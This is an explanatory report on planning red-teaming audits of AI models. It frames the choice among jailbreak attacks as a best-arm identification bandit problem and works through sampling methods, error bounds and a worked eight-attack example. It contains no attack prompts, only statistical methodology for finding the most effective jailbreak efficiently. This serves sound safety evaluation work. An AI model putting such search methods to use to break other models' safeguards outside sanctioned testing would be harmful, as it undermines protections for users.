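# Allocating a limited red-teaming query budget as a best-arm identification problem

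## Red-teaming budgets as a bandit problem

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In AI, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red teams often search for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour in a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the method as a pillar of AI risk assessment, but warns that red teams sometimes fail to find vulnerabilities. A team can miss a vulnerability because nobody thought of the right attack, because it tried the right attack too few times, or because it spent its queries on weaker attacks. The last two are sampling problems, which statisticians have studied since the 1950s.

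The target is the AI model or system under test. A request is one harmful task from a test set, such as helping to build a phishing website. An attack, which researchers often call a jailbreak, is a method of altering or wrapping a request to try to make the target comply. A query is one call to the target. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, scores each response as a success or a failure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which the judge scores the attack a success.

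Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. An auditor wants to know that probability, but the observed ASR can be far from it. If an attack succeeds on 10 of 50 requests, its observed ASR is 20%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 11% to 33%.

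### Why queries are scarce

A team with ten attacks and fifty requests can try every combination once with 500 queries. Current audits are much larger. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had 1,500 attack variants, 360 requests and four models to test. Trying every combination would have taken at least 2.16 million queries, which they considered prohibitively expensive. Instead, they ran all the variants on a sample of 40 requests, which still took about 240,000 queries, and then ran more queries only on the variants that did well.

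The target's fee is only part of the cost, because each response also has to be judged. Two runs of *AutoRISE* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, together cost about $116, and judging took between 54% and 72% of the spending in each because three judge models scored every sample. Timm and colleagues also used three automated judges for each response, then had staff label 600 responses by hand to check the judges.

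Time is also limited, because providers cap how many calls a customer can make per minute and skilled attackers are few. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. A team also can't count on reusing old results. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that an attack that works against one combination of model and defence may fail against another, so the team has to spend more queries on each new combination.

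### Succeeding often and learning the answer

The multi-armed bandit is the standard mathematical model for dividing a limited number of trials among options of unknown quality. Its name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of them, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. Each machine is an arm and each play is a pull. In a red-teaming audit, each attack is an arm and each query is a pull, with a reward of 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails.

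The gambler wants to win as much as possible while playing. Theorists measure a strategy's shortfall by its cumulative regret, which is the sum, over all pulls, of the best arm's rate minus the rate of the arm pulled. Some red-teaming teams share the gambler's aim, such as those that need many examples of harmful output to train a filter. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) applies regret-minimising algorithms to the choice of jailbreak.

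An auditor usually uses queries to learn something, and successes along the way have no value in themselves. Bandit theory calls this pure exploration. Its best-known form is best-arm identification, the search for the arm with the highest success rate. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) explains the difference with two kinds of product test. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment is a loss, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics firm testing several formulas for a cream cares only about the one it finally sells, so the right measure is simple regret, the difference between the best arm's rate and the rate of the arm finally recommended.

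Suppose that attack A succeeds on 20% of requests and attack B on 15%, and that an auditor who does not know this has 1,000 queries. If the auditor spends 950 on A and 50 on B, the expected number of successes is 197.5, close to the maximum of 200. But 50 queries give only a rough estimate of B's rate, so B has about a 17% chance of appearing stronger than A. An even split lowers the expected number of successes to 175 but cuts the chance of this error to about 2%.

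Bubeck and colleagues proved that this conflict is general: the smaller the cumulative regret a strategy guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be in the long run. Simple regret falls as fast as possible only if the strategy pulls every arm a number of times proportional to the budget, whereas a strategy that is good at minimising cumulative regret pulls the weaker arms a number of times that is only logarithmic in the budget. However, they also found that with small or moderate budgets, a strategy that minimises cumulative regret can give a better final recommendation than an even split, so such strategies are worth considering for an auditor with a few hundred queries.

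Statisticians also study this problem, in a field called ranking and selection. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace the problem to agricultural and clinical experiments of the 1950s, in which researchers who had shown that several grains or drugs differed then had to determine which was best. The field shares its founding papers with bandit theory, and *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* (2026) equates its central problem with best-arm identification. Ranking and selection typically assumes normally distributed measurements with unknown variances, while best-arm identification typically assumes outcomes that are bounded or nearly so, which suits queries scored 0 or 1.

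### Four questions an auditor can ask

The best way to spend queries depends on what the auditor wants to find out. There are four common versions.

- Which attack is strongest, for a fixed budget? The team sets the number of queries in advance and wants the smallest chance of naming the wrong attack.
- Which attack is strongest, at a fixed confidence? The team sets the permitted chance of error, say 5%, and wants to reach an answer with as few queries as it can.
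- Which are the k strongest attacks? This is top-k selection, and it suits a team that will hand developers a shortlist of problems to fix. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved a lower bound on the samples it requires at a fixed confidence.
- Which attacks exceed a limit? This is the thresholding bandit. Timm and colleagues asked a question of this kind when they counted an attack as "universal" only if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a risk domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

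A team can pose either of the last two questions with a fixed budget or a fixed confidence. If it fixes the budget, it knows how many queries it will use but has to accept whatever reliability results, while fixing the confidence sets the reliability but may take more queries than the team would like. The number of queries needed to answer a question at a given reliability is its sample complexity. *Red-Bandit* (2025) describes a system that uses a bandit to choose among attack styles, and states that sample-complexity bounds determine how many queries the system needs to identify the best style with high confidence.

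### The inverse-square law

All four questions require distinguishing between two success rates, or between one rate and a limit. A short calculation gives the number of queries needed.

If an attack has true success rate p, one query gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that outcome is p(1 − p). The average of n independent queries has variance p(1 − p)/n. Its standard deviation, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the error takes four times as many queries.

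Now take two attacks with rates p₁ and p₂ and send n queries with each. The variances add, so the difference between the observed rates has standard deviation

√{ [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n }.

For a reliable ranking, the true gap Δ = p₁ − p₂ has to be some multiple z of this standard deviation. With z = 1.645, the stronger attack comes out ahead 95% of the time. Solving for n gives

n = z² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ².

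The gap is squared in the denominator. For attacks A and B, with success rates of 0.20 and 0.15, the bracket is 0.2875 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so the auditor needs about 311 queries with each attack. If B's rate were 0.175, which halves the gap, the auditor would need about 1,318. Low success rates have smaller variances, which reduces the number of queries a little, but the gaps are also small against a well-defended target. To rank an attack that works 2% of the time above one that works 1% of the time, an auditor needs about 800 queries with each.

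The calculation assumes an even split. A better procedure can reduce the number of queries by a constant factor, but that number still grows with the inverse square of the gap. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) considers K coins, one of which is more biased towards heads than the others by an amount proportional to ε. Any algorithm that makes fewer than a certain constant times K/ε² flips will, on some of these problems, name the wrong coin with a probability of at least 1/12.

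The same law holds when an attack's success rate is compared with a fixed threshold. Timm and colleagues calculated how many queries it takes to confirm that an attack exceeds their 75% threshold, allowing a 5% chance of accepting an attack exactly at the threshold and a 20% chance of rejecting one above it. An attack whose true success rate is ten points above the threshold takes 103 queries. Their formula gives 441 queries for a margin of five points and 21 for twenty.

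### What counts as a pull

Language models usually choose each token (a word or piece of a word) by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so its output is in theory deterministic, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

An auditor can therefore pull an arm by sending the same prompt again and sampling a new response, or by applying the same attack to a new request. Repeating a prompt shows how often the attack works on that one request, while trying new requests shows how often it works across the test set, which is what the ASR is meant to capture. Under deterministic decoding, a repeated prompt returns the same response, so only a new request adds information.

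Using new requests instead of repeating old ones can make an ASR estimate much more precise. Suppose the target is deterministic and attack A works on exactly one request in five. An auditor who spends 100 queries on ten requests, each repeated ten times, has only ten distinct observations, and the estimate of A's rate has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. With 100 different requests, the standard deviation is 4 points. Repeats add some information when decoding is random, but for estimating an ASR a repeat is never more useful than a new request, because repeating requests doesn't average out the differences between them.

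In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much models' responses to the same harmful request vary. Larsen sent 876 requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature zero, depending on the model, and for roughly 12% to 24% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero partly to rounding effects in the hardware and partly to inconsistency in the judge.

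Even with random decoding, most requests got the same label all five times, which favours spending queries on new requests. But Larsen sent the requests without any attack. He also found that a model's answers were less stable on the prompts it complied with more often, so responses to attacks that sometimes succeed may well vary more than those he measured.

Resampling is useful when the question concerns one particular request, or when the auditor runs out of new requests. Timm and colleagues had 72 per domain, far fewer than the 311 that the formula requires for A and B. But the formula assumes an unlimited supply of requests. If the auditor cares only about those 72 and the target is deterministic, 72 queries determine an attack's ASR exactly, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether the result generalizes to other requests. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi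 and colleagues, 2024) uses a bandit to compare models and prompts in this finite setting, where each pull tests a method on an example it hasn't yet been tried on.

### Eight attacks

In this example, an auditor has eight attacks, A to H, whose true success rates are 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. The auditor knows which attacks are available but doesn't know their success rates. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above for each attack in a direct comparison with A.

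| Attack | True success rate | Gap to A | 1/gap² | Queries with each attack to rank A higher, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 400 | 311 |
| C, D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 | 68 |
| E, F | 0.05 | 0.15 | 44 | 25 |
| G, H | 0.02 | 0.18 | 31 | 15 |

B takes about twenty times as many queries to rule out as G does, but an even split gives them the same number. Elimination algorithms avoid this waste by dropping weak attacks early. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) measures the difficulty of finding the best arm by the sum of 1/gap² over all the other arms. Here the sum is about 751, of which B contributes 400. The sum is only a rough guide to the number of queries needed. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) shows that the true minimum at a fixed confidence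 has no such simple form.

C and D have the same rate, so no number of queries can single out the three strongest attacks. For near-ties, the number of queries needed grows without limit as the gap closes. Hong and colleagues describe a remedy called the indifference zone, which the statistician Robert Bechhofer introduced in 1954. The experimenter names the smallest difference worth detecting and requires a reliable choice only when the best option leads by more than that. An auditor who does not care about differences under two percentage points can set that threshold beforehand and avoid using queries to resolve them.

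These calculations rest on four assumptions:

- Pulls are independent, so that the outcome of one query has no effect on the outcome of the next.
- Success rates are stable, which fails if the provider patches the target or changes its filters halfway through the audit.
- The judge is correct and scores as successes only the responses that really are successes, and all of them.
- The list of arms is known and fixed before the first query, so an attack that nobody put on it gets no queries, however strong it is.

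## Finding the strongest of eight attacks with 2,400 queries

Suppose the auditor in the eight-attack example has a fixed budget of 2,400 queries and wants to identify the strongest attack, which is A. An even split gives each attack 300 queries, slightly fewer than the 311 needed to rank A above B 95% of the time. A better split would give A and B more queries, but the auditor doesn't know which attacks are weak until the first results come in.

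### Three ways to divide the queries

Uniform sampling is the even split. The auditor sends 300 queries with every attack and recommends the one with the highest observed success rate.

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced Sequential Halving. The method divides the budget equally among several rounds, divides each round's share equally among the surviving arms, and drops the weaker half after each round. With K arms there are log₂K rounds, rounded up, so eight attacks take three rounds of 800 queries. The first round uses 100 queries on each of the eight attacks, the second uses 200 on each of the best four, and the third uses 400 on each of the best two.

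Successive Rejects drops one arm at a time. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed it with a schedule that depends only on the budget n and the number of arms K. By the end of phase k, every surviving arm has had

n_k = (n − K) / [L(K) × (K + 1 − k)]

pulls in total, rounded up, where L(K) = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K). The factor L(K) keeps the total within the budget. For eight attacks it is about 2.218, and the schedule is as follows.

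| Phase | Attacks still in | New queries with each | Running total for each | Queries in the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 135 | 135 | 1,080 |
| 2 | 7 | 20 | 155 | 140 |
| 3 | 6 | 25 | 180 | 150 |
| 4 | 5 | 36 | 216 | 180 |
| 5 | 4 | 54 | 270 | 216 |
| 6 | 3 | 90 | 360 | 270 |
| 7 | 2 | 180 | 540 | 360 |

The phases add up to 2,396 queries, with four left over from rounding. Successive Rejects is more cautious than Sequential Halving. It uses 45% of the budget before dropping any attack, while Sequential Halving uses a third and then drops four at once. As a result, the last two attacks get 540 queries each under Successive Rejects and 700 each under Sequential Halving.

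### How often each method confuses A with B

We can also use the formula for the standard deviation of the difference between two observed rates to calculate the chance that B's observed rate is higher than A's. The table shows this chance for the final comparison, first using all the data on the two attacks and then using only the data from the last round.

| Method | Queries with each, all rounds | Chance that B leads | Queries with each, last round only | Chance that B leads |
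|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 300 | 5.3% | 300 | 5.3% |
| Successive Rejects | 540 | 1.5% | 180 | 10.5% |
| Sequential Halving | 700 | 0.7% | 400 | 3.1% |

Successive Rejects ranks arms on all the data collected so far, and would do worse than an even split if it didn't. Sequential Halving, in its standard form, ranks the survivors on the current round alone. This simplifies the mathematics because each round is independent of the earlier eliminations, but an auditor who only wants to pick the winner has no reason to discard the 300 earlier results for each finalist. Including them reduces the chance of confusing A and B from 3.1% to 0.7%. An even split would need 5,600 queries to do as well.

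Data from the early rounds tend to overstate a surviving attack's success rate, because attacks survive partly through luck. An auditor who also wants to report success rates for the two finalists can use all the data to choose between them, but estimate each one's rate from only its last 400 queries.

Sequential Halving can also eliminate A before the final. The chance that A misses the top four in the first round is negligible. In the second round, A is eliminated if two of the other three remaining attacks beat it. The probability of this is about 0.3% if the auditor uses only that round's 200 queries, and well under 0.1% if the auditor also counts the first round. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from the comparison with B.

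These figures assume that the results for different attacks are independent, which holds if each attack runs on its own randomly chosen requests. Running every attack on the same requests can make the comparison more precise. If A also succeeds on two-thirds of the requests on which B succeeds, then only A succeeds on 10% of requests and only B on 5%, and the variance of the difference on a single request drops from 0.2875 to 0.1475. With 300 shared requests, even uniform sampling would rank B above A only about 1.2% of the time. Sharing requests makes the comparison less precise if the two attacks tend to succeed on different requests.

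Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen developed algorithms that exploit such correlations without knowing them in advance, in *Covariance adaptive best arm identification*. Their guarantees are for the fixed-confidence problem, and the number of queries needed to rule out an arm depends on the variance of the difference between two arms instead of each arm's own variance. They also found that comparing an arm with a similar, slightly better one sometimes rules it out with the fewest queries, even if the better arm is not the best overall. In an audit, this would apply to attacks that differ only in detail and mostly succeed on the same requests.

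### Measuring how hard the problem is

The sum of 1/gap² over the weaker attacks is about 751 here. Audibert and colleagues add a term for the best attack, using its gap to its nearest rival, B. That term equals B's contribution of 400, so the total, which they call H1, is about 1,151.

Their second measure, H2, is the largest value of i/gap², where i is an arm's rank from strongest to weakest. B, in second place, gives 2/0.0025 = 800. D, in fourth place, gives 4/0.01 = 400, and every other attack gives less, so H2 is 800. H1 is always at least H2 and at most H2 × log(2K), where log is the natural logarithm here and below. H1 adds up the difficulty of all the comparisons, while H2 reflects the point at which an elimination method is most likely to go wrong.

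Audibert and colleagues argue that a good method needs a budget on the order of H1. They tested this on seven artificial problems in which the best arm had a success rate of 0.5. In one, a second arm had a rate of 0.48 and eighteen others had 0.37. With budgets close to H1, Successive Rejects and a well-tuned rival found the best arm fairly reliably on every problem, and Successive Rejects made clearly fewer errors than uniform sampling. The auditor's 2,400 queries are about twice H1. The eight attacks are also easier to tell apart than H1 alone would indicate, because H1 doesn't account for variance. An outcome with a success rate of 0.2 has a variance of 0.16, compared with 0.25 at a rate of 0.5.

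The problem becomes much easier if the auditor will accept an attack that is nearly the best. An auditor who names B by mistake has still found an attack that works 15% of the time, so the 5.3% error rate of uniform sampling lowers the expected success rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Simple Regret* that Sequential Halving benefits from this tolerance without being told how large it is. For a tolerance ε, they replace H2 with the largest value of i/gap² among the arms that fall short of the best by more than ε, divided by the number of arms within ε/2 of the best. This measure falls from 800 to 400 with a tolerance of 0.05, which makes B acceptable, and to about 133 with a tolerance of 0.10, which also admits C and D.

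### Choosing each query separately

Elimination methods change their plans only between rounds. UCB-E, which Audibert and colleagues proposed alongside Successive Rejects, chooses every query in light of all the results so far. It gives each attack a score,

observed success rate + √(a/s),

where s is the number of queries the attack has had and a is a constant that the user sets. The next query goes to the attack with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which halves each time an attack's number of queries quadruples. With a = 1.44, the bonus is 0.12 after 100 queries and 0.06 after 400. An attack with a low observed rate therefore gets another try once the leaders' bonuses have shrunk far enough.

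The parameter a is hard to choose. If it is too small, the algorithm concentrates on the current leader and samples the others too little, and if it is very large, the algorithm becomes uniform sampling. In the theoretical analysis, the recommended value is proportional to n/H1, which gives the 1.44 used above for the eight attacks. But H1 depends on the gaps, which an auditor does not know before the audit.

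Estimating H1 during the run is risky. If the estimate is too high, the bonus is too small, and A may get no more queries after an unlucky start, leaving its low early estimate uncorrected. If the estimate is too low, the weak attacks use up queries that A and B need. Audibert and colleagues built an adaptive version that estimates H1 as it runs. With a suitable setting of its remaining parameter, it beat Successive Rejects in all their experiments, including one designed to make the adaptive version fail, but they could not prove a guarantee for it. They suggest that Successive Rejects loses because its schedule is too rigid and keeps sampling an arm until the end of a phase even when that arm is clearly about to be eliminated.

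### Guarantees larger than 100%

Each of these methods comes with a proven upper limit on its chance of error. For Successive Rejects, Audibert and colleagues proved that

chance of error ≤ [K(K − 1)/2] × exp{ −(n − K) / [L(K) × H2] }.

For Sequential Halving, the bound of Karnin and colleagues, in the form given by Parupudi and Ghatak (2025), in *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration*, is

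chance of error ≤ 3 log₂K × exp{ −n / [8 × H2 × log₂K] }.

With eight attacks and 2,400 queries, the second formula gives 9 × exp(−0.125), or about 7.9. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. The bounds for Successive Rejects (about 7.3) and UCB-E (about 34,000) are vacuous too. Yet the direct calculation puts the true error of Sequential Halving at around 3%, or under 1% with reused data. Its bound falls below 1 only at about 42,000 queries and reaches 5% at about 100,000.

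If Successive Rejects eliminates A at the end of phase k, at least one of the k weakest attacks remains and has beaten it. The proof therefore adds up the chances that each of the k weakest attacks beats A in phase k, over all seven phases, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 comparisons. The bound is loose because the proof treats every comparison as though it were as hard as the hardest. If the auditor uses the true gaps instead, the same sum gives 0.46, which is at least a valid probability.

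The rest of the slack comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded outcomes is likely to fall from its true value. The inequality covers every distribution between 0 and 1, so it must hold even for the largest possible variance. For the last comparison, with 540 queries for each attack, it gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that B beats A, while the actual chance is about 1.5%.

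Such bounds are more useful for showing how the error changes with the size of the problem. They show that the error falls exponentially as the budget grows, and which features of the problem determine the rate. Under uniform sampling, the rate depends on K divided by the square of the smallest gap, because every attack gets as many queries as the closest rival does. For the eight attacks, that quantity is 3,200, while its counterpart for Successive Rejects, L(K) × H2, is about 1,774. If the auditor adds 92 more attacks that each work 2% of the time, the first rises to 40,000 and the second to about 14,500. By this measure, the advantage of Successive Rejects grows from a factor of 1.8 to 2.8.

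In the same comparison, Parupudi and Ghatak point out that uniform sampling has a slightly better guarantee than either elimination method if all the weaker arms trail the best by the same amount. The elimination methods do far better when one rival is close and the rest are far behind, which is roughly the situation in the eight-attack example. To predict the error at a particular budget, an auditor would do better to simulate the audit a few thousand times with plausible success rates.

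### The cost of not knowing the gaps

Better proofs can tighten these constants, but two results limit how good any method can be. The first concerns L(K), the factor in the bound for Successive Rejects that grows like the logarithm of K. Many researchers had expected a better method to remove it. At a fixed confidence, reaching a small error probability δ takes roughly H × log(1/δ) samples, where H is the sum of 1/gap² over the weaker arms. This suggests a fixed-budget error of about exp(−n/H).

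Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that no method can achieve this on every problem. For any method, there is at least one problem on which the chance of error is at least of order

exp{ −n / [log(K) × H] }.

On that problem, the budget has to be of order H log K rather than H. Log K is about 2.1 for eight attacks and 7.3 for the 1,500 variants that Timm and colleagues tested. Successive Rejects is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to constant factors.

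The extra queries are needed because the budget is set in advance. In the fixed-confidence setting, an algorithm that discovers small gaps can keep sampling. With a fixed budget, it has to divide up its queries before it knows how hard the problem is, and it may have used too many on the wrong arms by the time it finds out. Carpentier and Locatelli prove this with a list of K problems, each with a different best arm. Even an algorithm that is given the full list and only has to identify which problem it faces needs the extra queries.

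Like the upper bounds, this lower bound is not useful for numerical predictions. Its precise form has a constant of 400 in the exponent and holds only above a minimum budget. For problems as hard as the eight-attack example, that minimum is about 8,000 queries, and the lower bound on the error at that budget is indistinguishable from zero.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that, with only two arms, the fixed-budget problem can be easier than the fixed-confidence problem.

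### Why no method is best on every target

Carpentier and Locatelli's result is about the worst case, and an auditor might still hope for a method that does as well as possible on each target. A natural standard is the static oracle, a hypothetical auditor who knows all the success rates in advance and chooses the fixed split of queries whose error shrinks at the fastest exponential rate as the budget grows. For the eight attacks, the oracle would send nearly half the queries with A, about two-fifths with B and a tenth with the other six together.

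Researchers in ranking and selection have designed many adaptive procedures whose split approaches the oracle's as results accumulate. It was unclear whether any of them could also match the oracle's error until Goldberger (2026) proved, in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, that with three or more arms none can do so on every problem. The theorem covers a broad class of distributions, including outcomes scored 0 or 1.

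The proof uses a baseline target and seven alternatives. On the baseline, attacks 1 and 2 are close together at the top, and attacks 3 to 8 trail them, each by much more than the one before. On one alternative, attack 1 is weaker than on the baseline and attack 2 is stronger, so attack 2 clearly leads. On each of the other six, the only change from the baseline is that one of the trailing attacks is strong enough to beat all the rest.

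Suppose the auditor is facing one of the alternatives, but by chance the results look like those from the baseline. The algorithm will then divide its queries as it would on the baseline and name the wrong attack. Such misleading results become less likely as the algorithm sends more queries to the attacks whose rates differ between the alternative and the baseline. The algorithm's split on the baseline therefore determines how likely this error is on each alternative.

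To match the oracle on the first alternative, the algorithm has to give attacks 1 and 2 its entire budget. To match it on the alternative where attack j is strongest, it has to give attack j at least 1/(1 + √(j − 1))² of the budget. For attacks 3 to 8, these shares are about 17%, 13%, 11%, 10%, 8% and 8%. The requirements add up to 167% of the budget, so the algorithm cannot match the oracle on every alternative.

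With eight attacks, every algorithm has some target on which its error shrinks at most 60% as fast as the oracle's, so it needs about 1.67 times as many queries to reach the same small error there. With three attacks the factor is 1.17, and it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attacks. These factors apply to very large budgets and deliberately difficult targets, so an auditor won't necessarily need 67% more queries in the eight-attack example.

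Goldberger describes the result as showing that the fixed-budget problem has no complexity. He defines a complexity as a measure of difficulty for each problem that no algorithm can beat and that a single algorithm attains on every problem. The fixed-confidence problem has one, which the Track-and-Stop algorithm attains as the permitted error goes to zero. An earlier paper by Degenne had ruled out a fixed-budget complexity for two arms with outcomes of 0 or 1, and for normally distributed outcomes with at least e^(80/3) arms, or about 380 billion. Goldberger's proof covers three or more arms.

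An auditor therefore has to choose a method based on a guess about the target. Sequential Halving does well if most attacks are clearly weak, but eliminating attacks early helps less if many are nearly tied.

### When an even split is hard to beat

Even if no method is best on every target, one method might still do at least as well as another on all of them. Uniform sampling is the obvious method to replace, but whether it can be replaced without risking a worse result on some target depends on the number of attacks.

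Goldberger reports that, for two attacks with outcomes of 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues showed that no algorithm can beat an even split on some problems without doing worse on others. Kaufmann and colleagues had already shown that, for two arms with normally distributed outcomes, the best split gives each arm queries in proportion to its standard deviation. If an auditor compares only A and B, that rule gives A about 53% of the queries, so splitting them evenly loses almost nothing.

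With three or more arms, however, Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025) constructed an elimination algorithm that dominates uniform sampling in how fast the error shrinks as the budget grows. Given this later finding, Hwang and Park (2026) state Wang and colleagues' result too broadly in *Box Thirding*, where they omit the restriction to two arms.

The domination result applies to normally distributed outcomes with equal variances, and red-teaming outcomes don't quite meet those conditions. The variance of a query's outcome is 0.16 for attack A but about 0.02 for G and H. The calculations for the eight attacks still support the same conclusion. An auditor with three or more attacks and enough queries for several rounds has little reason to split the queries evenly, unless there is time for only one round.

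### How many rounds an audit needs

A fully adaptive method such as UCB-E waits for each result before choosing the next query, which could mean 2,400 consecutive steps. Red teams usually send many queries in parallel, and a human judge may take days to score a batch of responses. So the number of times the auditor has to review the results and adjust the plan matters as much as the number of queries.

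Sequential Halving suits this way of working because its number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of attacks. It takes three rounds for eight attacks, five for thirty and eleven for 1,500. Successive Rejects takes seven phases for eight attacks and would take 1,499 for 1,500.

Even two rounds give most of the benefit. Suppose the auditor sends 200 queries with each of the eight attacks, then 400 more with each of the two leaders. A misses the second round about 0.3% of the time. If A and B both advance, each has 600 queries in total, and B finishes ahead about 1.1% of the time. The total error is about 1.4%, compared with 5.3% for a single round and 0.7% for the three rounds of Sequential Halving with reused data. Successive Rejects uses seven phases and does no better than this two-round plan, with an error of 1.5%.

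Theory supports the same conclusion for the fixed-confidence problem. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that uses an average of three batches and, as the permitted error goes to zero, needs no more samples than the best fully sequential method. For an ordinary error limit such as 5%, the number of batches needed by a second version grows with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the difference between the two best arms. Halving the gap between A and B would therefore add only a constant number of batches but roughly quadruple the number of queries. In the paper's experiments, batching needed far fewer rounds than the sequential method and not many more samples.

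## Querying until the strongest attack is known with 95% confidence

Suppose the auditor has no fixed query budget but must identify the strongest attack in the library and be wrong at most 5% of the time. The auditor doesn't know the attacks' true success rates, so the method has to meet the 5% limit whatever those rates are. It also needs a rule for when to stop querying.

### The minimum number of queries

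Garivier and Kaufmann proved a lower bound on the average number of queries, E[τ], that any such method needs:

Suppose each query to attack a succeeds independently with probability μ_a, and one attack has the highest success rate. Any method that identifies the strongest attack with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the success rates are, needs an expected number of queries E[τ] ≥ T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ), where 1/T* = max over w of { min over λ of Σ w_a × d(μ_a, λ_a) }. Here w_a is the share of queries given to attack a, and λ ranges over the sets of success rates under which a different attack is strongest. Both d and kl denote the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two success-or-failure distributions with the given success probabilities. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05.

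The permitted probability of error is δ, and kl(δ, 1 − δ) is the amount of evidence needed to stay within it. This is 2.65 for δ = 5% and 4.50 for δ = 1%, so the stricter limit raises the minimum expected number of queries by only 70%.

T* measures how hard the attacks are to tell apart. The true success rate of attack a is μ_a, and λ is any other set of rates under which a different attack would be the strongest. The divergence

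d(μ, λ) = μ log(μ/λ) + (1 − μ) log[(1 − μ)/(1 − λ)]

is the average evidence against λ from one query with an attack whose true rate is μ. The share of queries that go to attack a is w_a. For a given split, the inner minimum is the speed at which evidence builds up against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. The best split makes that speed as high as possible.

With only A and B in the library, the hardest alternative is one in which both attacks succeed about 17.5% of the time and B is ahead by a hair. T* is then about 461, and the minimum is about 1,220 queries for the two attacks together. When two rates are close, a good approximation is

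E[τ] ≥ 8p(1 − p)/Δ² × kl(δ, 1 − δ),

where p is the midpoint of the two rates and Δ the gap. If B's rate were 0.19 instead of 0.15, the midpoint would be 0.195 and the minimum about 33,300.

The simple formula for ranking A above B gave 311 queries with each, or 622 in total, which is about half of 1,220. But that is enough only if the auditor already knows that the rates are five points apart. An auditor who doesn't know the gap also has to rule out B being slightly ahead, which is much harder to distinguish from the truth than a five-point lead for B.

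For all eight attacks, T* is about 557 and the minimum is about 1,480 queries. The ideal split gives 41% of them to A, 42% to B, about 5% each to C and D, 2% each to E and F, and 1% each to G and H. The six weaker attacks add only about 260 queries to the number needed to separate A from B. For normally distributed outcomes with variance σ², T* lies between 2σ²H1 and 4σ²H1, where H1 is the sum of inverse squared gaps used for fixed budgets.

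### Track-and-Stop

The ideal split depends on the true success rates, so an auditor can't calculate it in advance. Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop algorithm estimates it during testing by repeating four steps.

1. Estimate each attack's success rate from all the results so far.
2. Calculate the split that would be ideal if those estimates were correct.
3. Send the next query with the attack that is furthest behind its ideal share. If any attack has had fewer than √t − K/2 queries, where t is the total so far and K the number of attacks, send it with the least-tried of those instead.
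4. Compare the leader with every rival, and stop once the evidence against each of them passes a boundary.

Without the exception in step 3, an attack whose first few queries all failed by chance could drop out of the audit permanently.

The evidence in step 4 is a log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the results fit the claim that the leader is stronger than a given rival than the claim that it isn't. For attacks a and b, with N_a and N_b queries, it is

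Z = N_a × d(p_a, p_ab) + N_b × d(p_b, p_ab),

where p_a and p_b are the observed rates and p_ab is the success rate of all their queries pooled. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that a boundary of log[2t(K − 1)/δ] keeps the error below δ for outcomes scored 0 or 1, however the auditor divides the queries.

This boundary is hard to reach. With 2,400 queries, Sequential Halving with reused data picks A more than 99% of the time, and A and B end up with 700 queries each. If their observed rates match their true ones, Z is about 3.0, far below the boundary of 13.4. The auditor very probably has the right answer but can't claim 95% confidence in it, because similar results could also come from a target on which the two attacks are nearly tied.

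Under the ideal split, Z grows by about 1/T* per query, so it reaches the boundary after roughly 8,200 queries, over five times the theoretical minimum. Garivier and Kaufmann also suggest a lower boundary, log[(log t + 1)/δ], which reduces the total to about 2,900. They had no proof that it is safe, but in their simulations it was still more cautious than necessary. An auditor who requires a formal guarantee therefore needs almost three times as many queries as one who accepts a rule that has worked in simulations.

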